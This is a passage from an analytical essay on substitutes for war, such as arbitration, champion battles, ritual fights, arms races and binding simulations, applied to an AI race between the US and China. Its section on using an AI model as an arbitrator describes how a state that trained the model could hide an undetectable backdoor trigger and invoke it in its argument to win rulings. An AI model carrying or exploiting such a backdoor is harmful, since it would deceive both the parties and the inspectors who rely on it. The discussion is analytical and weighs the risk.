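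In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the United States and Britain agreed to submit American claims for damage done by Confederate warships built in Britain to five arbitrators. The American president and Queen Victoria each chose one, and the king of Italy, the president of Switzerland and the emperor of Brazil each chose one of the others. The treaty set rules for what a neutral state had to do to stop such ships from leaving its ports. Britain denied that these rules had been the law in the 1860s but let the arbitrators apply them.

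The arbitration nearly collapsed in early 1872, when the United States included the claims for prolonging the war and Britain threatened to withdraw. The arbitrators resolved the crisis by announcing, before they heard the main case, that such claims had no basis in international law. That September they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. The British arbitrator dissented at length, but Britain paid the following year.

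The payment was about 4 per cent of the British government's annual revenue, far less than a war in defence of Canada would have cost, so the award was well inside the bargaining range. Britain could be fairly sure of that beforehand, because the ruling on the larger claims had limited what it could lose. Britain also gained from the rules themselves, because its navy depended on neutral countries not building raiders for its enemies, and in a future European war the neutral shipyards might have been American.

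### Argentina rejects the Beagle Channel award

Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel near the tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration by five judges from the International Court of Justice, with the British Crown formally issuing the award. The judges gave all three islands to Chile, and Britain announced the result in May 1977.

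The islands mattered mainly because they could support a Chilean claim to Atlantic waters. Argentina's military government declared the award void in January 1978. By December it had prepared an invasion, and its ships were already at sea when Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè. In January 1979 both governments asked the Pope to mediate and promised not to use force.

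In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share much of the disputed sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina did not. Argentina then lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and its military rulers gave way to an elected government the following year. The treaty of November 1984 left the islands with Chile and most of the disputed waters with Argentina. About 80 per cent of Argentine voters had approved it in a referendum a few days earlier.

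The 1977 award was not self-enforcing because it gave Argentina none of the islands, and the Argentine generals expected to do better by force. By 1984, Argentina stood to receive more from a settlement and had reason to expect less from a war. The mediator's terms alone were not enough, since Argentina held out against a similar proposal for more than three years. But the mediation stopped an imminent invasion and kept the peace until a deal was possible. Unlike the judges, the Pope could also trade islands for sea instead of deciding who had the better legal claim.

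### China ignores the South China Sea award

China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters close to the Philippines. In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both states had joined the convention, which allows one member to start certain cases without the other's agreement. China refused to take part and did not name an arbitrator, so the president of the convention's tribunal in Hamburg appointed the remaining arbitrators.

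In July 2016 the arbitrators decided almost every point in favour of the Philippines. They found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in the South China Sea, and held that China had violated Philippine rights, among other things by building an artificial island on a reef. They had no power to decide who owned the islands and rocks. China called the award null and void. It kept its bases, and its coastguard has continued to confront Philippine vessels.

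The balance of power made the result predictable. China could hold the waters against the Philippines alone with few losses, so it would accept little less than everything it claimed. The main risk was that the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines, might join a war, but China judged correctly that the United States would not fight to enforce the award. China had also never agreed to this particular case, so it had made no new promise that it would be embarrassed to break.

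### How often states obey

Studies of many disputes are more encouraging than the last two cases. *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) examined rival claims to territory, maritime areas and cross-border rivers, and found that states were more likely to carry out an agreement if an international institution had actively helped to reach it. *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication* (Gent and Shannon, 2010) reported that binding procedures ended such claims more often than mediation or direct talks did.

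But states choose which disputes to submit. Meirowitz and colleagues, citing work by Todd Allee and Paul Huth, report that just over 30 territorial disputes have gone to an international court or arbitrators since the First World War. Huth and Allee's data cover 348 territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995, so only about one in ten took this route.

States choose which disputes to submit to arbitration, and this can make its record look much better than it deserves. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 20 are minor and 80 are vital, and losers would obey an award in 90 per cent of the minor disputes and 20 per cent of the vital ones. The compliance rate would be 90 per cent if states submitted only the minor disputes, but 34 per cent if they submitted all 100. A high compliance rate therefore cannot show that arbitration would work in a dispute that might otherwise lead to war.

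Allee and Huth found in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006) that leaders turn to judges when they expect fierce opposition at home to any concession. A leader who would lose office for giving up territory voluntarily may survive if a court orders it. On this view, arbitration helps by removing a domestic obstacle when both governments are already willing to settle, but it presupposes a verdict they can both accept. Prawer is more sceptical and argues in a thesis on territorial conflicts that most arbitrations are attempts to manage a conflict rather than resolve it.

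### Which AI disputes an arbitrator could decide

An arbitrator needs facts that can be established and a rule to apply to them. It also helps if the losing state can tolerate the outcome. Some disputes over AI meet these conditions.

When one state blames another for a cyberattack, arbitrators may not need to prove who ordered it. The closest precedent is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them. Arbitrators could reason in the same way about an attack launched from a state's data centres.

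The case also shows what could go wrong. Britain refused to hand over naval orders that the court had asked for, because they were secret. A state that has traced a cyberattack would have a stronger reason to refuse, since its evidence may come from its own access to the rival's networks. The arbitrators could examine the evidence in private, but then the accused state could not answer it. Albania also refused to pay the damages of £843,947, and the two countries did not settle the matter until 1992.

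A breach of an agreed limit on computing power would suit arbitration better. Experts could, for example, use a data centre's records and equipment to determine whether it had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train one model. The agreement could also specify a remedy that needs no cooperation from the loser, such as allowing the other side to exceed the limit by the same amount. Similarly, if a member of the World Trade Organization breaks the rules and doesn't put things right, the organisation can authorise the injured member to impose trade barriers in return. Members brought 427 disputes to it between 1995 and 2011, according to Meirowitz and colleagues. Extra computing power is a more dangerous remedy than a tariff, however, because both sides could end up abandoning the limit.

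Arbitration would also be too slow. The *Alabama* arbitrators reached their award 16 months after the treaty, the South China Sea case took three and a half years, and the Beagle Channel case took nearly six. A developer can train a new model in a few months, so the two states would need to appoint a permanent panel in advance and give it the power to order a pause while it investigated.

Disputes over chip contracts are the easiest to arbitrate. If an American company takes payment for chips and then fails to deliver them to a Chinese customer, arbitrators can decide who bears the loss. Under a 1958 convention, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce arbitration awards against companies, with a few exceptions such as conflict with public policy. International tribunals can therefore issue enforceable decisions in business disputes. Born (2012) says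 legal commentators agree that international tribunals in general lack this power, but considers that view flawed and incomplete.

A state may refuse to let an outside body rule on the policy behind a broken contract. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization about American export controls on chips. The United States replied that the organisation was not the place to decide questions of national security.

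Washington would give the same answer, more forcefully, on who may build superintelligence. No treaty covers this, so arbitrators would have to invent a rule. Either state might regard defeat as the permanent loss of its independence, and nobody could limit the possible loss in advance in the way the *Alabama* arbitrators did. Arbitrators could rule on violations if the two states first agreed on a rule, for example that neither may build superintelligence, but the rule itself is in dispute, and the present US-China talks are not close to agreeing on one. A mediator might get further by looking for trades like the one between islands and sea, perhaps greater access to chips in return for inspections of data centres.

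### An AI model as arbitrator

Two states that cannot agree on a human arbitrator might agree on an AI model that both have inspected. This extends the proposal to use a model as a trusted third party for comparing secrets. A model could also speed up arbitration by reading millions of pages of evidence in hours. Mediation as Hörner and colleagues describe it requires a mediator who will walk out when the rules say so, and a fixed program might do this more reliably than a diplomat whose career depends on a deal. However, the computer mediator used by Casella and colleagues also followed its rules reliably, and it produced no more peace than direct talks.

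Inspecting an AI arbitrator would not settle whether it was fair. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no amount of testing will find. A state that had trained the arbitrator could include the trigger in its written argument to get a favorable ruling. Training the model jointly would reduce this risk, but each side would still have to trust the other's data and code.

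Another weakness is that if both states hold a copy of the model, each can test thousands of versions of its case and submit the one that wins most often, which no lawyer can do with a human judge. The states could limit this by choosing the model at random from a large pool after both had submitted their arguments. Or they could copy the structure of a human panel, with one model from each side and a third from a country that both accept, but the third would have the deciding vote, so they would still need to find a neutral party.

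Citizens would also need to trust the award. If Allee and Huth are right, a ruling helps a leader because citizens respect the court. The Pope had that kind of authority in two largely Catholic countries. A Chinese leader would struggle to justify a painful concession by citing an American model, and an American president would have the same trouble with a Chinese one. Leaders could more easily defend a ruling by human arbitrators who used jointly tested models to examine the evidence, at least on questions such as how much computing power a data centre had used.

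## Champions, limited battles and ritual fights

Rivals who can't agree on a judge can still agree to settle their dispute with a limited fight. A few soldiers might fight for each side, or the two armies might meet in a single battle, with the winner taking what is in dispute. People die in such a contest, unlike when rivals draw lots, but the result depends at least partly on military strength.

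### Champions who fought for land

Around 546 BC, Sparta and Argos both claimed Thyrea, a plain between their territories that Sparta had occupied. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, their armies met there and agreed that 300 men from each side would fight for it. Everyone else marched home so that neither army could help its champions if they were losing.

By nightfall 597 of the 600 men were dead. The two surviving Argives ran home to report a victory. The last Spartan, Othryades, stayed behind, stripped the Argive dead of their weapons and carried them to his own camp. When the armies came back the next day, both sides claimed to have won, Argos because more of its men had survived and Sparta because its man had held the field. The argument led to the full battle that the champions' fight was meant to replace. Sparta won it, with heavy losses on both sides.

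A clearer rule would have settled who had won, but the more serious flaw was that a fight between 300 picked men from each side tests how good a state's best soldiers are, not how many others it has. Suppose A has the larger army and would win a war six times in ten, but the champions are evenly matched. The contest is then worth 0.5 to A. War is worth the same, 0.6 minus A's losses of 0.1, so A has no reason to agree to the contest. If A did agree and lost, it would still have all but 300 of its men, and it would have the same reason to fight on as the loser of a winner-takes-all draw.

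Argos never dropped its claim. The historian Thucydides reports that in 420 BC, more than 120 years later, it asked Sparta for a treaty that would let either city challenge the other to a battle for the same land. Neither could do so during a war or a plague, and the winner could not chase the loser across the border. The Spartans thought the idea foolish but accepted it because they wanted Argos on their side. Argos then allied with Athens instead, so neither city used the clause.

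In a story told by the Roman historian Livy, Rome and the nearby city of Alba Longa each chose three brothers as champions and swore beforehand that the winning side's city would rule the other. The only survivor was a Roman, so Alba submitted. Alba's leader soon plotted against Rome and held his troops back from a battle they were supposed to join, and the Romans destroyed Alba. The story is legend, but the Romans who told it evidently found it believable that a city with an undefeated army would not stay obedient for long.

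### Contests over honour

Champions had more success when they fought only for honour. In 1503, when France and Spain were at war over the Kingdom of Naples, a captured French knight, Charles de la Motte, mocked the courage of the Italians fighting for Spain. To settle the matter, 13 Italian knights fought 13 French ones near Barletta on 13 February. Each man staked his horse, his armour and 100 ducats. The Italians won. The French had been so confident that they came without the money, and the Italians held them until they paid.

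The losers complied because the stakes were tiny compared with what they would have lost by refusing. Control of Naples did not depend on the result. Ten days later the Spanish defeated the French at Ruvo, and by early 1504 the French had lost the whole kingdom through ordinary fighting.

Kings sometimes offered to fight each other for more than honour. Edward III of England claimed the French throne, and in July 1340, while besieging Tournai, he wrote to Philip VI of France with three proposals. They could meet in single combat, they could each bring 100 men, or their armies could fight outside the city within ten days. Edward was 27 and Philip was in his mid-forties. Edward addressed the letter to "Philip of Valois", since calling him king would have conceded the dispute. Philip replied that a letter to such a person could not be meant for him, and the duel never took place.

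Philip would have had good reason to refuse even if he had been the younger man, because he already held the throne. Suppose Edward had a 20% chance of taking it by war and a 50% chance in a duel. A duel would have cut Philip's chance of keeping the throne from 80% to 50%, so it would have made sense for him only if the damage he expected from fighting the war exceeded 30% of the throne's value. Edward could make the offer at little risk and look brave when Philip refused. The war continued, with interruptions, until 1453.

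### One battle as a legal verdict

A battle between whole armies tests more of each side's strength than a duel does. In *The Verdict of Battle* (2012), the legal historian James Whitman argues that eighteenth-century rulers treated such battles as a kind of trial. According to Legal History Blog's summary of the idea (2012), both sides agreed to be bound by the result, and the winner was entitled to the spoils, which could include a kingdom. Commanders on both sides usually had to choose to fight, because an unwilling army could often march away. The champions at Thyrea had lacked a customary way to identify the winner, but in these battles it was the army that still held the field at the end of the day.

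One of Whitman's examples is the conquest of Silesia, a rich Austrian province that Frederick II of Prussia invaded in December 1740. Frederick beat the Austrians at Mollwitz in 1741 and again at Chotusitz on 17 May 1742. The armies at Chotusitz were of similar size and together lost about 11,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The Austrians withdrew, and less than four weeks later their ruler, Maria Theresa, agreed to give up most of Silesia. According to The New Republic, Whitman holds that even she accepted the conquest as legitimate because Frederick had won it in battle.

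That is hard to believe. Maria Theresa was also at war with France and Bavaria in 1742, and peace with Prussia freed her troops to fight them. Frederick broke the peace himself in 1744 because he feared she would soon be strong enough to take Silesia back. She later allied with France and Russia to recover the province, and Prussia's hold on it was secure only after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. If Chotusitz was a verdict, the two sides went to war over it twice more. Whitman could reply that they still accepted battle as the way to settle the dispute, but a substitute for war has to end the fighting.

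Historians' main criticism of Whitman is that he gives law too much credit for restraining war. Eighteenth-century wars were less destructive than many later ones, but historians usually attribute this to culture and politics, as The New Republic's review points out. Officers on both sides were mostly aristocrats who shared a code of conduct, and rulers were reluctant to risk expensive professional armies. If law did restrain these rulers, a new treaty might restrain others and revive the practice of settling disputes by battle. If they stopped fighting only when it suited them, a battle could settle a dispute only when both sides already had reason to accept the result.

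Whitman attributes the end of the practice to a change in how people saw battle. In a passage that The American Conservative reprinted, Whitman writes that eighteenth-century Europeans saw battle as a legal wager and were willing to let chance decide it. In the nineteenth century people came to see it as the judgement of history, which made it "something much grander and much more dangerous". A leader who believes that superintelligence will decide the future of the world is unlikely to accept defeat as readily as a king who lost a province to bad luck and could try to win another one later.

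### The "nothing fights" of the Maring

A small fight can be useful even if nobody agrees to be bound by it, because it shows each side how strong the other is. The Maring, a people of the New Guinea mountains, often fought in two stages, the first much milder than the second. *Pigs for the Ancestors* (Rappaport, 1984) describes both stages. The anthropologist Rappaport lived with the Tsembaga, a Maring group, in 1962 and 1963, after the Australian government had ended the wars, so the description relies on the memories of men who had fought in them.

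The Maring called the first stage a "nothing fight" or "small fight". The wronged group challenged the other to meet on a chosen field, usually with one or two days' notice. Each side sent men to clear the undergrowth, and whichever party arrived second waited at a distance until the first had finished. The fighters then lined up within bowshot of each other behind shields about five feet tall. Archers darted out to shoot and jumped back. Their arrows had no feathers and rarely killed anyone. The exchange could last four or five days.

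Allies stood in the same lines as the men who had the quarrel. Many of the allies had relatives on the other side and wanted the fight to end. One fight began when a man shot a passer-by in the buttock for drinking the juice of his sugar cane. Neutrals stood on a hill and threw rocks at both sides to make them stop, but the fight escalated.

Rappaport thinks the nothing fight also served as a show of force. If the sides looked equal, they might settle, and if one looked much weaker, it might flee. Some people told Rappaport that a group had fled in this way during a later round of the sugar-cane quarrel, but others disagreed.

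A small fight could make a deal possible by lowering one side's estimate of its chance in a war. Suppose A is sure that its chance of winning a war is 60 per cent. B thinks it is 80 per cent likely to have the better fighters, which would give it a 70 per cent chance, and 20 per cent likely to have the worse ones, which would give it a 30 per cent chance. B therefore puts its overall chance at 62 per cent. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by going to war, A insists on at least 50 per cent of the prize and B on at least 52 per cent, which is more than the whole. They then fight a small engagement that the better fighters would win three times in four, and B loses. B should now think it only 57 per cent likely that its fighters are better, which lowers its estimate of its chance in a war to 53 per cent. It will accept 43 per cent of the prize and A still wants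 only 50, so they can make a deal.

However, a nothing fight showed only who turned up on the first day, not who would still turn up a month later. That mattered in the next stage, which Rappaport calls the "ax fight". It could go on for weeks, with both sides standing behind their shields and taking few casualties while they waited for a day when the other's allies stayed at home. Allies grew tired of a quarrel that wasn't theirs, and the side that could keep them coming for longest often won.

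The Tsembaga fought their last war with a neighbouring group, the Kundagai, in 1953. One day their main allies did not come, and the Kundagai charged and killed 18 people, including six women and children. Rappaport estimates that the Tsembaga had numbered between 250 and 300 a generation earlier, so the attack may have killed about one in 15 of them. The Kundagai burned their houses, tore up their gardens and slaughtered their pigs, and the survivors took refuge with seven other groups. Another group fled without a fight, taking its families and pigs, when it heard that its most important allies were not coming. Andrew Vayda, who led the expedition Rappaport was on, collected similar accounts of flight from other Maring groups. His *Phases of the Process of War and Peace Among the Marings of New Guinea* (1971) describes Maring war as a series of steps at which the two sides could either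 stop or escalate.

Most ax fights ended in a truce, sometimes because both sides had lost the same number of people. The first war between the Tsembaga and the Kundagai, for example, stopped when each side had lost four. Each group then planted a ritual shrub on its own land, and by custom it could not start another ax fight while the shrub was in the ground. The typical truce probably lasted 10 to 12 years, but it did not settle the dispute, and both sides expected to fight again when they made it.

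### How deadly ritual warfare was

Fighting at long range was common well beyond the Maring. *The End of War in Papua New Guinea* (2014) calls open battle the "signature form" of warfare in the country's highlands, with both sides shooting from near the limit of their range and occasionally closing in. Someone who watched a few such battles might easily have thought highland warfare was mostly show.

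The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley disputed that impression in *War Before Civilization* (1996). Battles between small societies often killed only one or two people, but they were frequent, and raids and massacres killed many more. Keeley estimated that a typical tribal society lost about half a per cent of its people to war each year. In a group of 300, that comes to 45 deaths over 30 years. Other researchers, including the anthropologist Brian Ferguson, have objected that such comparisons rely too heavily on unusually violent societies.

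Even if Keeley's average is too high, the Tsembaga's losses show that a group could fight by the rules for weeks and then suffer a massacre in a single day. A ritual that limits violence can also make people more willing to start a fight. If a "nothing fight" kills nobody but leads to an ax fight half the time, a group that would never have started an ax fight directly may end up in one. Rappaport's evidence suggests that nothing fights escalated often, and perhaps usually.

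### Why a beaten stag walks away

Many animals settle disputes without a serious fight, even though they cannot make treaties. Red deer stags compete each autumn for groups of females, and the fights are dangerous. *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) reports that on the Scottish island of Rum, as many as 6 per cent of rutting stags are permanently injured each year and about 25 per cent show some damage. At a rate of 6 per cent a year, a stag that competes for five seasons has about a 27 per cent chance of permanent injury.

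Stags therefore usually test each other first. Wildlife Online's *Red Deer Breeding Biology* describes the sequence.

1. The stags roar at each other, sometimes for more than an hour and at a rate of three or more roars a minute.
2. If neither backs down, they walk stiffly side by side, a couple of metres apart, which lets each see the other's size and condition.
3. If they still seem evenly matched, they lock antlers and push.

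Clutton-Brock and Albon (1979) found in *The Roaring of Red Deer and the Evolution of Honest Advertisement* that stags that fight better tend to roar more often. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, citing their study, reports that roaring contests alone settle about half of the disputes between stags. A stag fights only about five times in a three-week mating season.

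Enquist and Leimar (1983), in *Evolution of Fighting Behaviour*, built a mathematical model of such contests, called sequential assessment. In each round, both animals get a rough impression of which is stronger. One impression may be badly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out as the rounds continue. If the typical error in one round is σ, the typical error in the average of n rounds is

σ / √n

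Suppose the true difference in strength is 1 and σ is 2. After one round, the weaker animal has a 31 per cent chance of thinking it is the stronger. The chance falls to 16 per cent after four rounds and 2 per cent after 16. If the difference were half as large, the animals would need four times as many rounds to be equally sure. Each round also uses energy and carries some risk, so an animal leaves once it thinks it is too likely to lose.

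The model predicts that contests between unequal rivals will end quickly, while those between equal rivals will last longer and involve bigger risks. Enquist, Leimar and colleagues tested this in 1990 on a small fish, *Nannacara anomala*, and found that fights lasted longer when the fish were closer in weight. These fish begin their contests with displays such as beating their tails, according to *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*.

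Rappaport suggested the opposite for the Maring, that rivals who looked equal might be more willing to settle. Both could be right, because two stags can't agree to share the females equally. One has to leave, and closely matched stags take a long time to find out which. People can divide land or pay compensation, so two groups that discover they are equal can agree on equal terms.

The losing stag leaves because it has learned that it would probably lose a fight, so the result doesn't depend on it keeping a promise. A state that loses a coin toss has learned nothing about its chances in a war and is as ready to fight as before. Unlike a lottery, a contest that reveals strength can therefore produce a self-enforcing result, provided that the winner doesn't demand more than the loser would expect to lose in a war.

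### Signals that are hard to fake

This works only if a weak stag can't sound like a strong one. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry's *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* describes biologists' two main explanations for honest signals. Faking some signals would harm an animal more than it would help, and other signals are impossible to fake.

A stag's roar seems to combine the two. Roaring for an hour is exhausting, and a stag can lose a fifth to a third of its weight in two weeks of intense rutting, so a weak stag can't keep up. Larger stags also have longer throats, which give their roars lower resonances. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)* describes experiments in which wild stags heard altered roars. The stags reacted more strongly to roars with lower resonances, which indicate a larger rival. Changing only the basic pitch made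 no clear difference.

Stags exaggerate their size by pulling the voice box down towards the chest as they roar, which lengthens the throat and makes them sound bigger. But the breastbone limits how far the voice box can drop, and since every stag can use the trick, a larger one still sounds larger.

Clutton-Brock found little good evidence that antler size predicts fighting ability in wild stags, although many biologists have thought that stags judge each other by their antlers. Studies that seemed to show a link often compared stags of very different ages, and older stags tend to have both larger antlers and larger bodies. However, a stag that loses its antlers does fight worse, and rivals soon challenge it.

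States competing in AI can exaggerate their computing power only so far, a little as a roaring stag can exaggerate the length of its throat only so far. But a stag roars with the same body it would fight with, while a country's most impressive AI model may be of little use to its army.

Winning a test of strength also doesn't protect the winner from others. Wildlife Online describes a stag that waited for a rival to win a fight, then charged the exhausted winner. If the United States and China weakened themselves in such a contest, other states could likewise take advantage.

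### Arms races that ended without a war

Two states can also compare their strength by building weapons they never use. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, argued that such an arms race could sometimes replace war. A state that got far enough ahead might gain, without fighting, what a victory would have brought.

The naval race between Britain and France is Huntington's clearest example. Before it began in the 1840s, the French navy was about two-thirds as strong as the British. France then built up its fleet, and by 1858 each country had 29 of the new steam-powered battleships. France moved on to ironclads, ships with iron armour, and in May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction while Britain had seven. But Britain had more industry and more iron. By 1866 it had 19 ironclads to France's 13, and France gave up the race. The two navies returned to roughly their old ratio without a war.

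Huntington writes that a state can accept defeat in an arms race "if this does not damage its vital interests". France could accept having the second-largest navy because it relied mainly on its army for security in Europe. France and Britain were also racing to build the same kind of ship, so each could count the other's. Huntington says comparison is much harder when the weapons differ, for instance when one side builds bombers and the other builds air defences. Even similar forces can be hard to count. In 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

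Huntington distinguished between arms races in numbers, where states build more of the same weapons, and races in quality, where they invent better ones. A race in numbers takes ever more money and soldiers, stirs up hatred of the rival and tends to leave one side clearly behind. A race in quality keeps restarting, because each new weapon makes the old ones less useful and gives the loser another chance. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States but, by Huntington's count, was only ten months behind with the hydrogen bomb. He therefore thought a technological race between the two might be "a most desirable form of competition".

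Huntington's essay lists 13 arms races since 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted it in 1987, the editors added how each race had ended. Five had led to war, three had ended in arms control agreements and four had petered out. The thirteenth, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still going on. On average, the races that led to war lasted about five years, those that ended in agreements about 10, and those that petered out about 20. The editors saw some support in this for Huntington's view that a race becomes less dangerous as it goes on.

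The figures are weaker evidence than they look. A war ends an arms race, so races that lead to war will be shorter even if the danger never changes from year to year. Four of the five races that led to war were part of the build-up to the Second World War, so they are not independent cases. Some states also build weapons because they already expect a war. Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that the danger depends on whether a state's circumstances really call for more arms. If they do, arming is the state's best policy even though it may provoke a war.

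### What a race in AI would decide

Competition over AI is a race in both quality and numbers. Developers look for better methods, which should favour equality on Huntington's theory. But they also compete to build data centres and buy chips, which should favour the richer side. Huntington found that new weapons usually didn't raise military spending, because they replaced old ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million to £32.2 million while the navy introduced the Dreadnought, a revolutionary battleship. New AI methods, however, have so far increased the demand for chips.

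The prediction of equality also assumes that winning one sprint gives no head start in the next. But unlike a better battleship, a better AI model can help its owner build the next one, and if that help is large enough, the leader will start each sprint further ahead. The race might then produce a clear winner, which would make its result easier to interpret but much harder for the loser to accept.

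It isn't obvious how the two sides would measure who was ahead. The rivals in the naval race counted battleships, which they would also have used in a war. States could compare computing power or test scores, but neither is a weapon. A state that was behind on one measure could claim that another mattered more, much as Argos and Sparta did after the battle of the champions. Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, argued in a comment on Huntington's essay that an arms race measures political strength only as long as both sides agree that it does. On his view, the Soviet Union could simply stop trying to match every American advance in the nuclear race.

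Whether the loser would accept the result depends on what it would lose. A country might accept second place in AI, as France accepted second place at sea, if it could still defend itself and its economy could still use the technology. But if winning the race would give its rival a decisive strategic advantage, the country could not safely accept losing and might start a preventive war before the race was over.

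A race for prestige would be much easier to settle. When American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, everyone could see who had got there first, and the Soviet Union gave up no territory or weapons as a result. The United States and China could similarly race to build the first AI system that cures a particular disease. The loser would probably accept the result, as the French knights did at Barletta, but the winner would gain no say over Taiwan or over who may build superintelligence.

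## Simulated wars and battles between machines

The more closely a contest resembles war, the better its result matches the outcome a war would have had. Two states could closely approximate a war by simulating it on a computer, or by fighting a real one with machines in place of soldiers. A simulation would kill nobody, and a war between machines might kill very few people.

### A simulation that binds both sides

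The idea of a binding simulation came up in 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. One commenter thought that any two sufficiently advanced AIs would go to war, because each could fake whatever evidence the other asked for. Another replied that war wastes resources, so rational AIs would agree on its likely outcome and divide things accordingly. When challenged with Fearon's point about private information, this commenter suggested that the AIs could commit beforehand to the result of a procedure that predicts the war, such as a simulation or a real war in 1 per cent of the universe.

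Between states, it might work like this.

1. A and B agree on a simulator and sign a treaty that says who gets what for every possible result.
2. Each gives the simulator its forces, its war plans and its secret weapons.
3. The simulator runs the war 1,000 times.
4. If A wins 600 of the runs, the treaty gives A 60 per cent of the prize.

A single run of the simulation would give everything to one side, which makes it a lottery without the losses of war. If the prize can be divided, averaging the results of many runs keeps the settlement within the bargaining range.

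The main attraction of a binding simulation is that secret weapons can affect the result. A state whose advantage depends on surprise can't safely show its weapon to a rival, or even let a neutral expert announce the odds. If the rival expected a 40% chance of winning and the expert says 20%, the rival will start looking for what it has missed. In a binding simulation, the rival has already agreed to accept the result before it learns of the weapon. As in a war, it discovers the weapon and suffers the consequences at the same time.

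A simulator that could check both sides' secrets would also avoid the limit that Bester and Wärneryd proved for arbitrators, because a weak state would gain nothing by claiming to be strong. The checking would depend on the tools for comparing secrets, which are still unproven.

Getting the loser to comply is harder. In the earlier example of the surprise weapon, once B knows about the weapon and can prepare for it, B would rather fight than honour the treaty. The AIs imagined on LessWrong could get round this by building a new AI together, in a place both could watch, and gradually moving all their resources to it. States can't hand over their armies like that, so they would have to carry out the verdict before the loser had time to adapt.

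### Why a rival might refuse to sign

In a later discussion on the same forum, a sceptic worked out a game in which the scheme fails. Alice is stronger than Bob, but Bob has a 50% chance of having a secret weapon, such as a way to break into Alice's military computers. A war moves 20 from the loser to the winner and also takes 2 from the winner and 10 from the loser, so the winner gains 18 and the loser loses 30. Alice always wins unless Bob has the weapon and she hasn't prepared for it. In that case, each side wins half the time and averages −6. Preparing lowers Alice's payoff by 3.

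Bob moves first and can propose a binding simulation, offer Alice 20 outright, or attack without warning. If he makes a proposal, Alice can accept it, fight at once, or search her systems for flaws and then fight. The simulation gives her 20 if Bob has no weapon and 0 on average if he has one. The table shows what Alice gets after Bob proposes a simulation.

| Alice's choice | Bob has no weapon | Bob has the weapon | Average |
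|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the simulation | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Fight unprepared | 18 | −6 | 6 |
| Prepare, then fight | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If Bob always proposes a simulation, Alice does better by refusing, because the proposal gives her time to remove his advantage. Bob then loses 30.

The sceptic found 17 equilibria, or combinations of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In each one, Alice and Bob sometimes fight. In the most plausible one, Bob offers 20 if he has no weapon and attacks at once if he has one. Alice accepts the 20 because no war could earn her more. They fight half the time, and on average Alice gains 7 and Bob loses 13. A commenter in the 2017 discussion had similarly guessed that a lack of information bad enough to make two sides fight may also be bad enough to stop them from agreeing to share what they know.

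Part of the problem is that the simulator assumes Alice fights unprepared, when in fact she would prepare if she refused the simulation. A fuller simulation would let the simulated Alice search for flaws too. Alice would then win every run and receive 20, more than the 15 she could get by refusing, so she would sign.

But now Bob won't propose the fuller simulation if he has the weapon, because he would lose 20 in it and only 6 on average in a surprise attack. A compromise doesn't help either. Bob will concede at most 6 if he has the weapon and at most 20 if he doesn't, since 20 is enough to secure peace. Alice would therefore get at most 13 on average, less than the 15 she can get by preparing for war. So no simulator, however accurate, can be acceptable to Alice and also to Bob both with and without the weapon.

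Changing the timing does work. If Bob could attack the moment Alice refused, before she had found the flaw, refusing would leave her with an unprepared war worth 6, so she would accept the original simulation, which is worth 10. Bob would also do better than he would by fighting, with or without the weapon. Alice would also accept the simulation if preparing cost her more than 8. The scheme therefore suits secret advantages that are slow or expensive to counter. An AI that could find and repair software flaws quickly would make preparing cheaper, giving a state in Alice's position more reason to refuse.

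The sceptic acknowledged that other payoffs might make arbitration stable. The game shows that a binding simulation doesn't always appeal to both sides, even when it would let them avoid a war.

### Who writes the rules

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, considers a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets have replaced their war with a computer simulation. Buildings survive, but the citizens whom the computer counts as dead have to walk into disintegration booths. Gartzke points out that such a war could show which planet was willing to suffer more, because the deaths are real, but not which was stronger, because the simulated attacks have no connection to either side's actual forces.

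A simulated war would also invite cheating. Each planet would be better off if it kept its own people out of the booths, and nothing enforces the agreement. The conflict might become a contest to hack the simulator.

Even honest states would disagree about the assumptions, such as how often a missile gets through and whether allies join. Each choice favours one side, so negotiating the rules amounts to negotiating the result. Gartzke thinks real fighting would probably break out over how to run the simulation. If the two sides did agree on all the assumptions, they would also agree on who would win, and could settle without running the simulation.

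Two states can agree on how a simulator should treat any given weapon without knowing which weapons the other has, so they would still learn something new from the simulation. But each state knows its own secret capabilities while it negotiates the rules, and will push for rules that favour them. This could reveal those capabilities. For example, a state that insisted on modelling attacks on satellites in unusual detail would be hinting to its rival that it could carry them out.

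### Forecasts that nobody can check

The two sides would also need a reason to believe the result. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very capable AI might not give them one. Forecasters usually show they are reliable by making many predictions and comparing them with what happens. A war between two particular great powers is a single event with no real test data, so forecasters have to rely on models full of simplifying assumptions. AI might improve those models, but it would be very difficult to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

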